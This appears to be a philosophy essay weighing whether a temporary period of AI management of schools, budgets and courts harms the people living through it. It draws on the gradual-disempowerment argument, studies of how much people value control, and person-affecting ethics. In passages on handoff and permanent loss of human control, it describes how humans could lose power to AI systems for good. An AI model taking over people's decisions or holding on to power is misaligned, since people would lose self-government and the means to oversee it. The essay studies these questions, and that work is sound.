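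The town could also reduce the AI's role. If residents took back the schools but left the budget and courts to the AI, they would again have something to argue about, and teachers to thank and blame. Some children would learn less than the AI would have taught them, and those children would have had no say in the matter. Residents would give up less if the AI drafted several budgets and they chose one. That would restore a real decision if the drafts reflected different priorities, but very little of one if the AI picked the drafts so that one was bound to win.

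AI management in itself deprives people of making the common decisions that the AI makes, and of the public careers, shared achievements and accountability to one another that came with making them. Better conduct by the AI can't restore these, because they depend on people making the decisions themselves. People would stop needing one another's work only if the AI also did most of the work, which the plan to secure resources makes likely but doesn't strictly require. Private authorship and friendship are at risk only if the AI manages people's lives as well as their affairs. Premise 2 is therefore true of self-government and of authorship in the shared world, and partly true of community. The loss may be fairly small for anyone who never wanted to govern.

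## How long the period would last, and whether its losses could be repaid

The argument's third premise is that humanity's gains after the accumulation period do not repay the people who lived through it. A defender of the plan will probably reply that the arrangement is temporary, and that humanity could take back decisions afterward, as a patient does after leaving them to a surgeon during an operation. How strong this reply is depends on how long the period lasts compared with a human life, and on whether governing later can make up for not governing now.

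### Losing something for good

People can lose self-government for good because they die before humans take power back, or because humans never take it back. The objection holds even if humans do take it back, since some people will die first. A prisoner who dies in the ninth year of a ten-year sentence has spent the rest of his life in prison, even though the sentence was temporary. If AI systems manage affairs for sixty years and then return every decision, humanity will govern itself again, but most people who were over forty at the start will have died before then.

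So the premise would still be true of them even if the promise to return power were completely reliable. The promise matters much more to the young and to people not yet born, who get nothing back if the period never ends.

### From a few months to ten thousand years

A handoff could be short. If AI systems took over decisions only to deal with an emergency, such as a hostile AI, and otherwise did little except prevent coups and protect people from manipulation, they might finish and hand decisions back within months. They might also return control because they concluded that people had overestimated the danger, or that the few who arranged the handoff should have asked everyone else first. Another reason might be that the next task, such as settling space, called for more powerful systems than anyone could yet trust. Even a system that found its own values had gone wrong might return control,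 if it was still honest.

People might also have work to do during this period. AI systems could be superb engineers before they were reliable at philosophy or long-range forecasting, and would then need to consult people whose judgement they trusted. They would also need to show people proposals and ask for their opinions to learn what they value. Citizens who spent two years on this would lose some self-government, but not obviously more than British voters lost when they went without a general election from 1935 to 1945. It would be odd to count that among their main losses from the war. If every handoff were that brief, the objection would be minor.

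The long reflection is at the other extreme. The philosopher William MacAskill describes it in interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable before committing civilisation to any one direction. In another interview MacAskill suggests "a million years or something". He points out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making errors just as bad. It would be a mistake, he argues, to spread those errors to other stars. He also thinks the delay is tiny compared with what is at stake, like the few minutes anyone should spend thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of its history as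 seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

Comparing ten thousand years of reflection to one person's seven hours of thinking about a career works for humanity as a whole, but not for the individuals who do the reflecting. The person choosing a career goes on to have it. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and if lifespans stayed as they are, only the last few would see the results.

MacAskill's long reflection differs from the accumulation period. He places it after humanity has become secure, and he wants people to keep making the judgements about right and wrong, with AI systems supplying arguments. He thinks it would be reckless to tell the "lapdog AIs" that run the economy to work out what is right and then do it, although he would consider passing such decisions to AI gradually over a very long time. People would share in an enormous common project, but they would have less freedom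 to act on their conclusions because the purpose is to keep options open. A generation that made up its mind in year 300 would have to wait. The losses from AI management would continue only if AI systems kept running the schools, budgets and courts while people debated.

The length of the accumulation period depends on what counts as secure. The states that own the most powerful AI systems might agree on an enforceable treaty within a few years. Securing resources around other stars would take far longer than a present-day lifetime, because even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest one. A period of a few decades is long enough to test the objection, and some people alive at the start would still see it end.

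### How the period might never end

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how humans could lose their influence permanently without any AI rebelling. They argue that states and markets serve people fairly well now partly because people vote and shop, but more because states and markets can't work without people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and clerks, who can refuse an order. If AI systems do all this work, institutions will no longer need people and will be under much less pressure to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens.

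People who wanted their courts back after thirty years would lack the leverage that earlier populations had over governments, when they could strike, withhold taxes, refuse to fight or revolt. Taxes would come from automated companies, machines would do the policing, and a strike would stop nothing important. People could still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect democratic procedures to survive while mattering less and less, as politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Attempts to protect people in one respect may weaken them in another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would go hungry, but citizens would depend on the state for money and the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

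Owning the resources may not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence over where society goes, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle even to afford land and energy. An accumulation period that goes well would look like relative disempowerment while it lasted, though the plan assumes that humans can reverse it whenever they like.

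This is an argument from incentives, and nobody has seen it happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Norway weakens the comparison with oil states because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive even when a government no longer needs its taxpayers. The AI systems in the plan are also aligned, and if their goals match people's, people could get their courts back by asking.

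Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole can drift away from what humans want even if each AI system does as its owner asks, because companies and states that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that don't. The drift would be strongest if rival owners controlled the systems. It would be weaker under one coordinated administration, but then whether humans got power back would depend on whoever coordinated it. The plan's defenders have as much reason as its critics to make sure the period ends, because the purpose of securing resources first is to let humans decide later how to use them, and they could never do so if the period were endless.

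### People aged 10, 40 and 70

Suppose the period lasts thirty years, every decision then returns to humans, and medicine has not lengthened anyone's life. Three people live in the same town: a girl of 10, a deputy headteacher of 40 and a retired bus driver of 70.

The girl is 40 when the period ends, and has missed the first 22 years of adult public life. She has never voted on anything that mattered or held a junior post in which she could learn from small mistakes. But she may live for another forty years or more, long enough to become a judge or a mayor. If she had a child at 30, she can still have a say in what the local secondary school teaches.

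The deputy head is 70. She expected to run a school in her fifties, but she has missed the decades in which people usually hold their most responsible jobs. She can vote, sit on the council and advise the new headteachers, who will need her help because few others remember how humans ran a school. Her own career is over, and her two children, who were 8 and 11 when the AI took over the schools, are now 38 and 41.

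The bus driver would be 100 when the period ended. *The Genetics of Extreme Longevity* reports that of Americans born between 1896 and 1905, 1 per cent of women and 0.1 per cent of men lived past 100. About half the women in that group were still alive at 72, so even a woman of 70 had only about a 2 per cent chance. People live longer now, but the bus driver would still almost certainly die before then. He would, though, have had half a century of elections, union meetings and arguments about the town's roads before the period began.

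The deputy head loses most, even though she recovers a little and the bus driver recovers nothing. She loses the largest and most valuable part of her public life, while the bus driver loses a few years near the end. The objection is therefore most serious for people in early middle age, but this depends heavily on how long the period lasts. If it lasted ten years, the deputy head would be 50 and could still run her school. If it lasted sixty, the girl would be 70 at the end and have even less to look back on than the deputy head.

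### Goods that belong to a time or a person

Some losses are easy to make up later. Someone who would have enjoyed serving on a jury at 45 can get much the same satisfaction from doing it at 75. If all the losses were like this, a long enough period of self-government afterwards would make up for them.

Other goods can't be postponed until the period ends. The deputy head had wanted to decide with the other parents what her children would learn at school. Even a considerate AI administration would take this from her, because her children will have finished school when the period ends and she can then do this only for other people's children.

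Political causes also belong to particular times. Suppose the bus driver had campaigned for twenty years to reopen a railway line. The AI might reopen it in a week, which would give him the railway but make his campaign irrelevant, or it might show that buses would serve the valley better. Either way, nobody will be arguing about the line thirty years later. He also spent every Thursday evening with the campaign's treasurer, and their friendship consisted largely of that work. He would welcome a new friend from another campaign, but that friendship wouldn't replace this one.

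David Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, gives a general reason why an equal amount of good later may not repay a loss. He denies that the value of a life is the sum of how well it goes at each moment. Suppose one life climbs from a miserable childhood to a contented old age, and another contains the same moments in reverse. Velleman expects most people to think the rising life better, though the sums are equal. He doesn't think this is because later years count for more. A politician offered ten years of success, and told only that they would come in his thirties or his fifties, would probably not care which, but he would care whether the success rewarded a long struggle or came just before a collapse.

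A closer comparison is Velleman's example of two lives that each include ten unhappy years of marriage. In one, the couple divorce and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the unhappy years lead to happiness with the same partner. Velleman thinks the life with one marriage may be better, even if the two are equally pleasant from day to day, because its bad years helped to produce the good ones. In his terms, the later happiness *redeems* the bad years in that life but only *offsets* them in the other. He adds that later well-being, however great, may be unable to offset some turns in a life.

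On this view, twenty enjoyable years on the regional council might only offset what the bus driver lost, because they would have nothing to do with his railway. But defenders of the plan can also use the distinction. If people chose the period knowingly, used it to write the constitution they would later live under, and took power back through their own efforts, the thirty years could be like the hard decade of a marriage that lasted. If the AI simply announced that it had finished, getting power back would be more like winning a lottery. But Velleman also holds that a bad year remains as bad as it was, whatever it later leads to, and that a person's interests at each moment matter in their own right.

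A book chapter with the same title as Velleman's, *Well-Being and Time*, defends the opposite view. On this account, a life is good on balance if the good in it outweighs the bad, and its story matters only when it affects the person's experience. The dispute depends on intuitions about examples, which are difficult to use because it's hard to picture the couple who stayed together without also picturing them as a little happier or prouder. Velleman says he isn't committed to every verdict he offers.

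The objection doesn't depend on his theory. A parent who adds up goods and bads can still believe that nothing of the same kind will replace her children's lost school years, while thinking that enough of other goods could outweigh the loss. For her, premise 3 depends on how much of those other goods there would be, which could be a great deal if people lived much longer.

### Centuries of self-government afterwards

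Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* supplies the numbers for the strongest reply to the premise, though it isn't about AI management. It argues that someone who cares only about people already alive should perhaps still care mainly about the far future, if there is even a small chance that some of those people will live for an extremely long time. Normally they shouldn't, because everyone now living will be dead by then.

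Their simplest case is a treatment that stops ageing. In 2019 about 0.13 per cent of Americans aged 30 died within the year. If people kept that risk for ever, they could expect to live about 1/0.0013, or 770, more years, whether they were 30 or 70. The deputy head, if treated in time, could therefore expect about 770 years of self-government after the period ended. Thirty years out of 800 is the same proportion as three years out of 80, and some countries have required young men to serve about three years in the army. She could run a school for a century and perhaps raise another family, but she would still have had no say in the schooling of her first children.

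Gustafsson and Kosonen don't claim that such a treatment is likely. They calculate how likely it has to be before the distant future dominates a person's prospects. Let *q* be the chance that the treatment works for someone who would otherwise expect 50 more years. With it, they can expect 93.7 years of life within the next century and about 675 after that. The years after the next century are then the larger part of what they can expect if

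675 × q > 93.7 × q + 50 × (1 − q),

which is true when *q* is above about 8 per cent.

Present trends do not make such lives likely. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* uses the survival rates of people over 110 to estimate a chance of about 13 per cent that anyone will reach 130 by 2100. The reply therefore depends on a medical breakthrough, which defenders of the plan may expect from advanced AI.

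Stopping ageing would also repay people only if the period was fairly short. At an annual risk of 0.13 per cent, the share of treated people who live to see the end falls as the period gets longer:

| Length of the period | Treated people alive at the end |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 96 per cent |
| 100 years | 88 per cent |
| 300 years | 68 per cent |
| 1,000 years | 27 per cent |
| 10,000 years | about 1 in 450,000 |

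If AI systems kept managing affairs throughout a 10,000-year reflection, only about 18,000 of eight billion treated people would outlive it. These figures leave out wars and global catastrophes, which would lower them, but a safer world could raise them a great deal. If the annual risk of death fell to one in a million, 99 per cent of people would survive the 10,000 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen also discuss *uploading*, in which a computer simulates a person's scanned brain. Uploading might allow far longer lives, but they recognise that the simulation might not be conscious, or might not preserve what matters in the original person's survival.

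Even a guaranteed future may be worth less to someone if they'll hardly be the same person by then. Many philosophers think that what matters in survival is a chain of memories and other psychological links from each stage of life to the next. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider a version of this view in which the connection weakens as the chain gets longer. If a person keeps a fraction *w* of their psychology from one year to the next, a year of life *n* years ahead is worth *w* to the power *n* times as much to them now as a year lived today, and an endless future is worth *w* / (1 − *w*) of today's years.

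With *w* at 99 per cent, the endless future is worth 99 years. A thirty-year accumulation period takes up about 26 of those, leaving 73 for everything after it. With *w* at 90 per cent, the endless future is worth only 9 years, and the period takes up more than 8.5 of them, leaving less than half a year. So centuries of later self-government would compensate people well if they change slowly but hardly at all if they change fast. Nobody has a reliable figure for *w*. Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge that any value below 100 per cent may overturn their conclusion about stopping ageing.

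About 60 million people die each year, so if the treatment takes ten years to develop, roughly 600 million will die before it arrives, probably including the bus driver. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite Eileen Crimmins's warning that treatments may have to begin very early in life, in which case today's adults would be too old to benefit. The girl might then live for centuries while the deputy head, who lost most, got nothing. AI systems might also lengthen the wait by slowing rapid technological change as a precaution, including the medical research that was supposed to repay people for the period.

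A longer life can make up for lost self-government only if humans also regain power. Someone who lives for 770 years in a world where humans never take back control loses centuries of self-government instead of decades, though they may still be very glad of the long life itself.

### Taking power back after thirty years

Even if the treatment works and the AI systems keep their promise, people will still have to be able to govern, and by then few of them will have done it. Spain offers some encouragement. Franco's dictatorship lasted 36 years, and when the country held free elections in 1977, anyone who had voted in the last ones, in 1936, was over sixty. Spain adopted a democratic constitution the following year and still has it. But Spaniards still staffed the ministries, courts and town halls under Franco, and they had democratic neighbours to copy. After thirty years of AI management,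 hardly anyone would have run a public institution, and people in neighbouring countries might be just as inexperienced.

Keeping parliaments and councils is a sensible precaution if the AI may hand decisions back, but their members can still lose the skill to govern, like the town council in the earlier example that could veto a budget but not write one. Consulting people about the AI's proposals wouldn't preserve the skill, because commenting on a draft gives no practice in choosing between bad options under pressure or carrying out the choice. People are usually good at judging difficult work because they once did something like it. The AI would probably take over the hardest decisions first, which are the ones people learn most from, and nobody would notice the skill disappearing as long as the AI performed well.

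People who lived for centuries would have time to relearn how to manage their own affairs, and could survive decades of bad budgets. But the AI would always be available as a better administrator, and every hospital closure would give people a reason to bring it back. The alternative is to keep some real decisions in human hands throughout the period. People would then have to accept worse schools or slower courts for thirty years to preserve an ability that would look like a waste of money the whole time.

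Some people may not want the power back. The girl, now 40, has lived well without it, and may be no more interested in running a town than most people are in growing their own wheat. If she turns the offer down, that could be because living through the period took away her taste for something valuable, or because governing was never worth much to people like her.

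## What studies show about how much people value deciding for themselves

If the girl who turns down the offer never cared much about governing, she lost little by going thirty years without it. Let *c* be the fraction of the value of a year of life that a person loses by living that year under AI management. If *c* is 10 per cent, ten years of AI management would be as bad for someone as losing one year of ordinary life. If *c* is 1 per cent, it would take a century for the loss to be that large.

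No society has lived under AI management, so nobody has measured *c*. Researchers have studied smaller losses of control, but people who lose control usually get different results as well. In all of these studies, it is therefore hard to tell how much people mind losing control and how much they mind the results.

### Paying to decide in the laboratory

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a two-stage experiment to separate the value people place on deciding from the value they place on the results. In the first stage, one participant, the principal, had the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost her more but made success more likely. She could keep this right or pass it to another participant, the agent. Before learning how much effort the agent would make, she stated the minimum she would require to let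 him decide. If he made exactly that much effort, she valued deciding and delegating equally.

Each option was in effect a lottery with known odds and payments. In the second stage, the experimenters offered her the same two lotteries with no project or decision attached, and asked what guaranteed sum she would accept in place of each. Someone who cared only about money would name the same sum for both, since she had treated the two options as equally good in the first stage. If she valued the lottery from delegating at 12 francs and the lottery from keeping control at 10, she had been giving up 2 francs in value to make the decision herself. Dislike of risk can't explain the difference, because it affects her answers in both stages. Most participants gave up something for the right to decide.

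The principal and the agent could want different projects, so deciding also meant having power over somebody else. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, removed that conflict. They recruited 108 people, largely students at the University of Delaware, and paired them anonymously. In the main version, each participant looked briefly at ten logic puzzles that she would have to solve later and ten that her partner would, and estimated the chance that each of them would get each puzzle right. Then she made ten choices between betting on herself to solve one of her puzzles and betting on her partner to solve one of his. Either bet paid $20 if it won. While choosing, she saw only her own estimates. If she had given herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 60, betting on herself meant knowingly giving up $2 on average.

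Participants bet on themselves 59.9 per cent of the time, whereas people with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have done so half the time. Overconfidence explains most of the difference, because participants would have bet on themselves 56.3 per cent of the time if they had followed their own estimates. Owens and colleagues attribute the remaining third or so to a preference for control. They estimate its average price at $0.62 to $1.19, depending on the method, which is 8 to 15 per cent of what participants earned from an average bet. In the published version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), the price range is the same but the gap is wider, with participants betting on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time when their estimates implied 56.4 per cent.

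Hardly any participants were close to that average. By the stricter method, 45 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule paid nothing for control, and six paid to avoid it. The other 18 gave up an average of $3.02, nearly two-fifths of the earnings from an average bet. If people differ as much in how they value control over government as they do over quizzes, most would lose little under AI management, while a minority would lose a great deal.

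When one bet looked better by more than 20 percentage points, nearly all participants took it, regardless of who had to solve the puzzle. Most of them would presumably also accept an AI that governed far better than people do, but they would still lose something they valued. Someone who would pay $1 for control and gives it up for $5 is better off overall, but she has lost control that was worth $1 to her.

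A long record of good decisions might shrink the premium if people pay for control partly because they don't know whom they are relying on. In one condition, Owens and colleagues told participants how well their partner had done on an earlier quiz and how many other people had solved each puzzle. The overall preference for betting on oneself almost disappeared because a few participants repeatedly bet on their partners, but the average premium per person was larger than in the other conditions. This is weak evidence, since only 26 people took part in that condition.

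Results from an 80-minute session may not carry over to decades of government. The premium may be too low, because people may care far more about their children's schooling than about a $20 bet. It may also be too high, because a participant fully controls her own answer to a puzzle, while a voter has almost no control over national policy. A person might pay 15 per cent to keep a whole decision but hardly anything to keep one vote in ten million.

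Wages are a larger stake. *What Will Workers Give Up to Avoid an Employer-Set Schedule?*, a summary of research on working hours by the company Soon, describes an experiment that Mas and Pallais ran inside a real hiring process and published in 2017. The average applicant would have given up 20 per cent of wages to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice. Applicants would have given up just as much to avoid irregular hours that they knew about before taking the job, so they seem to have minded working at awkward times more than having somebody else choose the times.

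### Voting rights and satisfaction in Switzerland

Political rights are closer to what people would lose in the accumulation period. Switzerland's 26 cantons make many of their own laws, and they differ in how easily citizens can propose laws or force a referendum, for instance in how many signatures a proposal needs. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reported that Swiss people were more satisfied with their lives where they had more direct democracy and more local autonomy. However, better policies could explain this even if nobody valued the right to vote on them.

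Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing citizens with foreign residents. Foreigners live under a canton's laws and use its services, but they can't vote. If direct democracy helped people only by producing better policies, both groups should benefit equally. Any extra benefit to citizens would have to come from having the right to vote.

Frey and Stutzer used more than 6,000 interviews from 1992 to 1994, in which people rated their satisfaction with life at an average of 8.2 out of 10. Citizens scored 0.55 points higher than foreigners in cantons with weak direct democracy, and 0.80 points higher in cantons with strong direct democracy. Frey and Stutzer interpreted the quarter-point difference as the value of the additional rights themselves. After allowing for income, health, age, language and other influences, they attributed about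 two-thirds of the benefit of direct democracy to having the rights and one-third to better results.

They estimated that a citizen with the rights of Basel-Landschaft, the most democratic canton on their index, was about 9 percentage points more likely to be completely satisfied than one with the rights of Geneva, the least democratic. Moving from the lowest income group to the highest made a difference of only 6.5 points.

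Frey and Stutzer found no clear link between a canton's turnout and its people's satisfaction, which suggests that having the rights mattered more than using them. This may give only limited support for letting an AI govern while a human council keeps a veto. A Swiss citizen who never signs a petition can rely on other people to sign one when a law is bad enough, but the right to overrule the AI gives much less assurance in the imaginary town where hardly anybody can draw up a budget.

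A quarter of a point is 3 per cent of the average rating of 8.2, but it may be a larger share of what makes a year worth living. If a year rated 5 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, an average year is 3.2 points above neutral, and a quarter of a point is about 8 per cent of that. Surveys don't establish where the neutral level is. The comparison is also between more direct democracy and less. People in Geneva still elected their government, whereas people under AI management might not do so in any meaningful sense.

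Frey and Stutzer's method assumes that foreigners share equally in the results of direct democracy, but they did not in at least one matter, citizenship. Hainmueller and Hangartner, in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, followed 1,400 Swiss municipalities from 1991 to 2009. Many used referendums to decide whether individual immigrants could become citizens, until federal court rulings led them to give the decision to elected councils. Naturalisation rates then rose by 50 per cent. Foreigners in places with more direct democracy may therefore have been less satisfied because of how voters treated them, rather than because they couldn't vote. Frey and Stutzer defend their assumption on the grounds that national law sets nearly all of foreigners' economic rights, but this doesn't cover citizenship.

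Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data from the Swiss Household Panel and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they adjusted for language. Language matters because French-speaking and German-speaking cantons differ in culture as well as in their voting rules. Frey and Stutzer had also adjusted for language and still found a link, so the two studies don't disagree simply because one left language out.

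*Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* also compares the 26 cantons and reports no substantial effect on happiness. It offers some evidence that using direct-democratic rights, rather than merely having them, makes people more satisfied with how democracy works. Frey and Stutzer had found the opposite pattern for satisfaction with life.

So the Swiss evidence is compatible with no effect on life satisfaction. But it doesn't show that self-government is worth nothing, partly because all the cantons it compares are democracies. People may also lose something valuable without feeling any less satisfied. A user of Nozick's result machine might rate her life 8 out of 10 and still have done less with it than she wanted. If that matters, satisfaction surveys are evidence about only part of *c*.

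### When a state takes over local decisions

American states sometimes take over a school district from its elected board, often because pupils do badly or the district has run out of money. These takeovers are closer to the plan than a canton with fewer referendums is, because residents lose a power they had and outside managers promise better results. In *Evaluating Education Governance* (2022), Beth Schueler and Joshua Bleiberg compared pupils' test results before and after takeovers that began between 2011 and 2016. They found no academic benefit on average, and English results tended to fall in the early years of a takeover.

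In *Takeover* (2018), the political scientist Domingo Morel argues that the takeover policy fell disproportionately on Black communities and weakened their political power, because school boards had been an important route into public office. These communities lost public careers like the deputy headteacher's, but the policy also set them below other communities, which an impartial AI wouldn't do.

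State takeovers of schools can last long enough to test whether people stop caring about self-government. New Jersey took over Newark's schools in 1995 and ran them for more than two decades, and residents were still campaigning to get them back near the end. But residents remembered having an elected board, and plenty of neighbouring towns still had one. They also disputed whether the state was running the schools well, so the case doesn't show what they would have wanted after twenty years of excellent schools.

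Michigan went further and let state-appointed emergency managers run whole cities in financial trouble. In 2012 voters repealed the law that gave these managers their strongest powers, but legislators passed a replacement within weeks. The vote could be a sign that people value self-government for its own sake, or equally that they feared cuts to wages and services. They had good reason for such fears two years later, when Flint, then under an emergency manager, began drawing its drinking water from a river without treating it properly and exposed residents to lead.

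These cases are good evidence against assuming that outside managers will perform as promised. We can learn little from them about *c*, because studies of test scores and elected offices don't measure how much worse a resident's year was. Also, management in the American cases was often not excellent, while the objection to the plan is supposed to hold even when management is excellent.

### People who already let AI decide

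Many people are willing to hand decisions to software if they keep a small part for themselves. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose participants were reluctant to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, but less reluctant if they could alter the predictions slightly. Perhaps people value authorship but don't need much of it. If so, an AI administration could reduce what residents lose by letting them make modest adjustments. But a small adjustment may only make people feel that a decision is theirs, which would remove their discomfort without returning what they lost.

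Opinion surveys suggest that many people would accept AI in politics too. In 2021, IE University in Spain reported that 51 per cent of Europeans in its survey supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. But respondents gave up nothing by answering, and may have been expressing a low opinion of their politicians. Most had also never used an AI system that could hold a conversation or make a political argument.

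Far more people have such systems now. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations. They looked for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, someone might ask Claude to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, then submit it even though it misstated their view.

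Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and even fewer had a severe potential to distort their judgements or actions. Moderate or severe potential for such distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Some people had Claude write every message they sent to a partner, and returned for the next one when the partner replied. A few came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and said they regretted it.

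The researchers found signs of regret or other evidence of misaligned action in about one in 5,500 conversations (0.018 per cent). They think the true rate is higher, because they saw each conversation on its own and most people who regret a message probably don't report back to Claude. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't establish why, but people may have come to trust Claude more, or different people may have begun leaving ratings.

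Users approved more often than average of conversations that had moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that what people like in the short term may conflict with what is good for them, but they also allow that people may have a robust desire to defer. If the residents of a town run by AI gave it high approval ratings, they could be getting what they want, or they could be enjoying something they would regret if they saw their situation clearly.

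The study can't show which it would be in a well-run town, because its users chose to ask Claude for help and could stop whenever they liked. Its definition of disempowerment also leaves out much of what the objection is about. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as disempowering if people still see the world accurately and act on their own values, and they don't count the loss of a skill unless people need it to do so. By that standard, well-informed citizens who freely let an honest AI write every budget might not be disempowered, even though they had stopped governing.

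### A working range for the cost share

None of these studies measures *c*, and no calculation can turn their results into a real estimate of it. For comparing the loss with the plan's benefits, 0 to 15 per cent seems a reasonable range to try. That range is for an average person under AI management that is honest, competent and leaves private life alone.

The bottom of the range fits the later Swiss studies, which found no clear effect on life satisfaction, and the laboratory experiments, in which many participants paid nothing for control. The true figure could be negative for people who find decisions a burden. The top of the range applies Owens and colleagues' highest average to a whole life, as if the AI made every decision the person would otherwise make. If common affairs made up only a third of what someone cared about deciding, the same premium would give a *c* of 5 per cent.

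The 15 per cent figure could still be too low, for two main reasons. First, people betting on a puzzle aren't sharing in a political achievement, or deciding with other parents what the local school should teach. Second, the figure leaves out damage to community, which none of these studies measured. If people saw much less of one another once they stopped needing one another's work, that could harm them more than losing their vote.

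A figure nearer 40 per cent is worth trying for someone who had built her life around public work, such as the deputy headteacher. The quarter or so of laboratory participants who paid for control gave up about that share of an average bet's earnings, though their choices only loosely resemble her career. Her loss might shrink over the years if she got used to the arrangement and found other things to do, or it might grow as her children finished school and her chance to become a headteacher passed.

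## Who can complain under a person-affecting view

The cost share *c* covers one person for one year. The total loss over an accumulation period also depends on whose years are counted. Suppose the world's population stays at eight billion, and people alive at the start live for another 45 years on average. If the period lasts 150 years, those people will live a total of 360 billion years under AI management. The whole world will live 1,200 billion, so 70 per cent of the years will belong to people born after the period began. According to a well-known argument, these later people have lost nothing. If that is right, most of the total loss disappears.

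### Worse for someone, or less good for people

Person-affecting views rest on the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone" (Derek Parfit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*). Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) divides this idea into several principles with very different consequences.

The two *strong narrow* principles are that an outcome can't be worse than another if it is worse for no one, and that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one. "Worse for" compares how the same person's life goes in two outcomes, so it applies only to people who exist in both. The *weak narrow* principle is that an outcome is worse in one way if it is worse for people, so other things can matter too.

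Parfit's *wide* principle doesn't require the same people to exist in both outcomes. Under it, an outcome is worse in one way if it is less good for people, in that it benefits those who exist in it less than the alternative would have benefited those who would have existed instead. This makes sense only if existing can benefit someone. Critics say it can't, since a benefit has to leave people better off than they would otherwise have been, and never existing isn't bad for anyone. Parfit answers that most benefits are good in themselves. Friendship, for example, is good for people because of what it is like, not because loneliness is worse. Fifty years of suffering would likewise be bad for whoever lived them, even if that person would otherwise never have existed. He argues that if such a life can be bad for someone, a happy life can be good for someone in the same way.

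Other views restrict whose interests count. *Presentism* counts only people who exist at the time of the choice, while *necessitarianism* counts only people who will exist whichever option is chosen. For the accumulation period, the two views count nearly the same people. The main difference is that necessitarianism also counts children conceived shortly before the period starts and born soon after.

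The table compares the period with a world in which it never began.

| View | People alive at the start | People born during the period | People born after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Can complain if the period makes their lives worse | Can't complain if their lives are worth living | Can't complain, and their happiness doesn't count in the plan's favour |
| Wide | Their losses count | Their lives count against the plan if they are less good than those of the people who would have been born instead | Their good lives count in the plan's favour |
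| Presentism or necessitarianism | Can complain if the period makes their lives worse | Hardly any of them count | They don't count |

The wide principle counts the people born during the period, which makes it attractive to somebody who objects to the plan. But it also counts the good lives of everyone born later, so benefits to possible people can outweigh losses to actual ones, and that contradicts premise 4.

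Parfit's preferred version of the wide principle counts both the total benefit and the benefit to each person. He thinks a million people with superb lives could be a better outcome than a hundred billion whose lives are barely worth living, even if the hundred billion had a hundred times as much well-being in total. But counting the benefit to each person doesn't help the objection if the distant future would have both more people and better lives. Anyone who wants to keep premise 4 as a claim about outcomes therefore needs a narrow or restricted view, and has to accept what it implies about people born during the period.

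### A complaint that shrinks each year

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that who exists depends on when conception happens. If a couple had conceived a month later, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. Small changes in people's routines are enough to cause this, and the effects spread. Parfit asks how many people could truly say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

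AI management would change daily life at least as much as railways did, and so would affect which people are born. Consider a boy born in the twelfth year of AI management in the imaginary town. His mother left teaching when the AI took over the schools, joined a choir and met his father there. The boy is healthy and well taught, but he will have no part in governing when he grows up. Without the AI, he wouldn't have existed. His life is well worth living, so on the narrow view the period isn't worse for him. The same is true of nearly everyone conceived more than a short time after AI management began.

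This is the *non-identity problem*, and Parfit thought it counted heavily against the narrow view. In one of his examples, Clare knows that any child she conceives now will die at forty, while a child she conceives in two months will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, waiting wouldn't have been better for her child, because she would have had a different child instead. The founders of an accumulation period are in Clare's position only if people born under human government would have had better lives, which is uncertain if AI management also improves health and safety.

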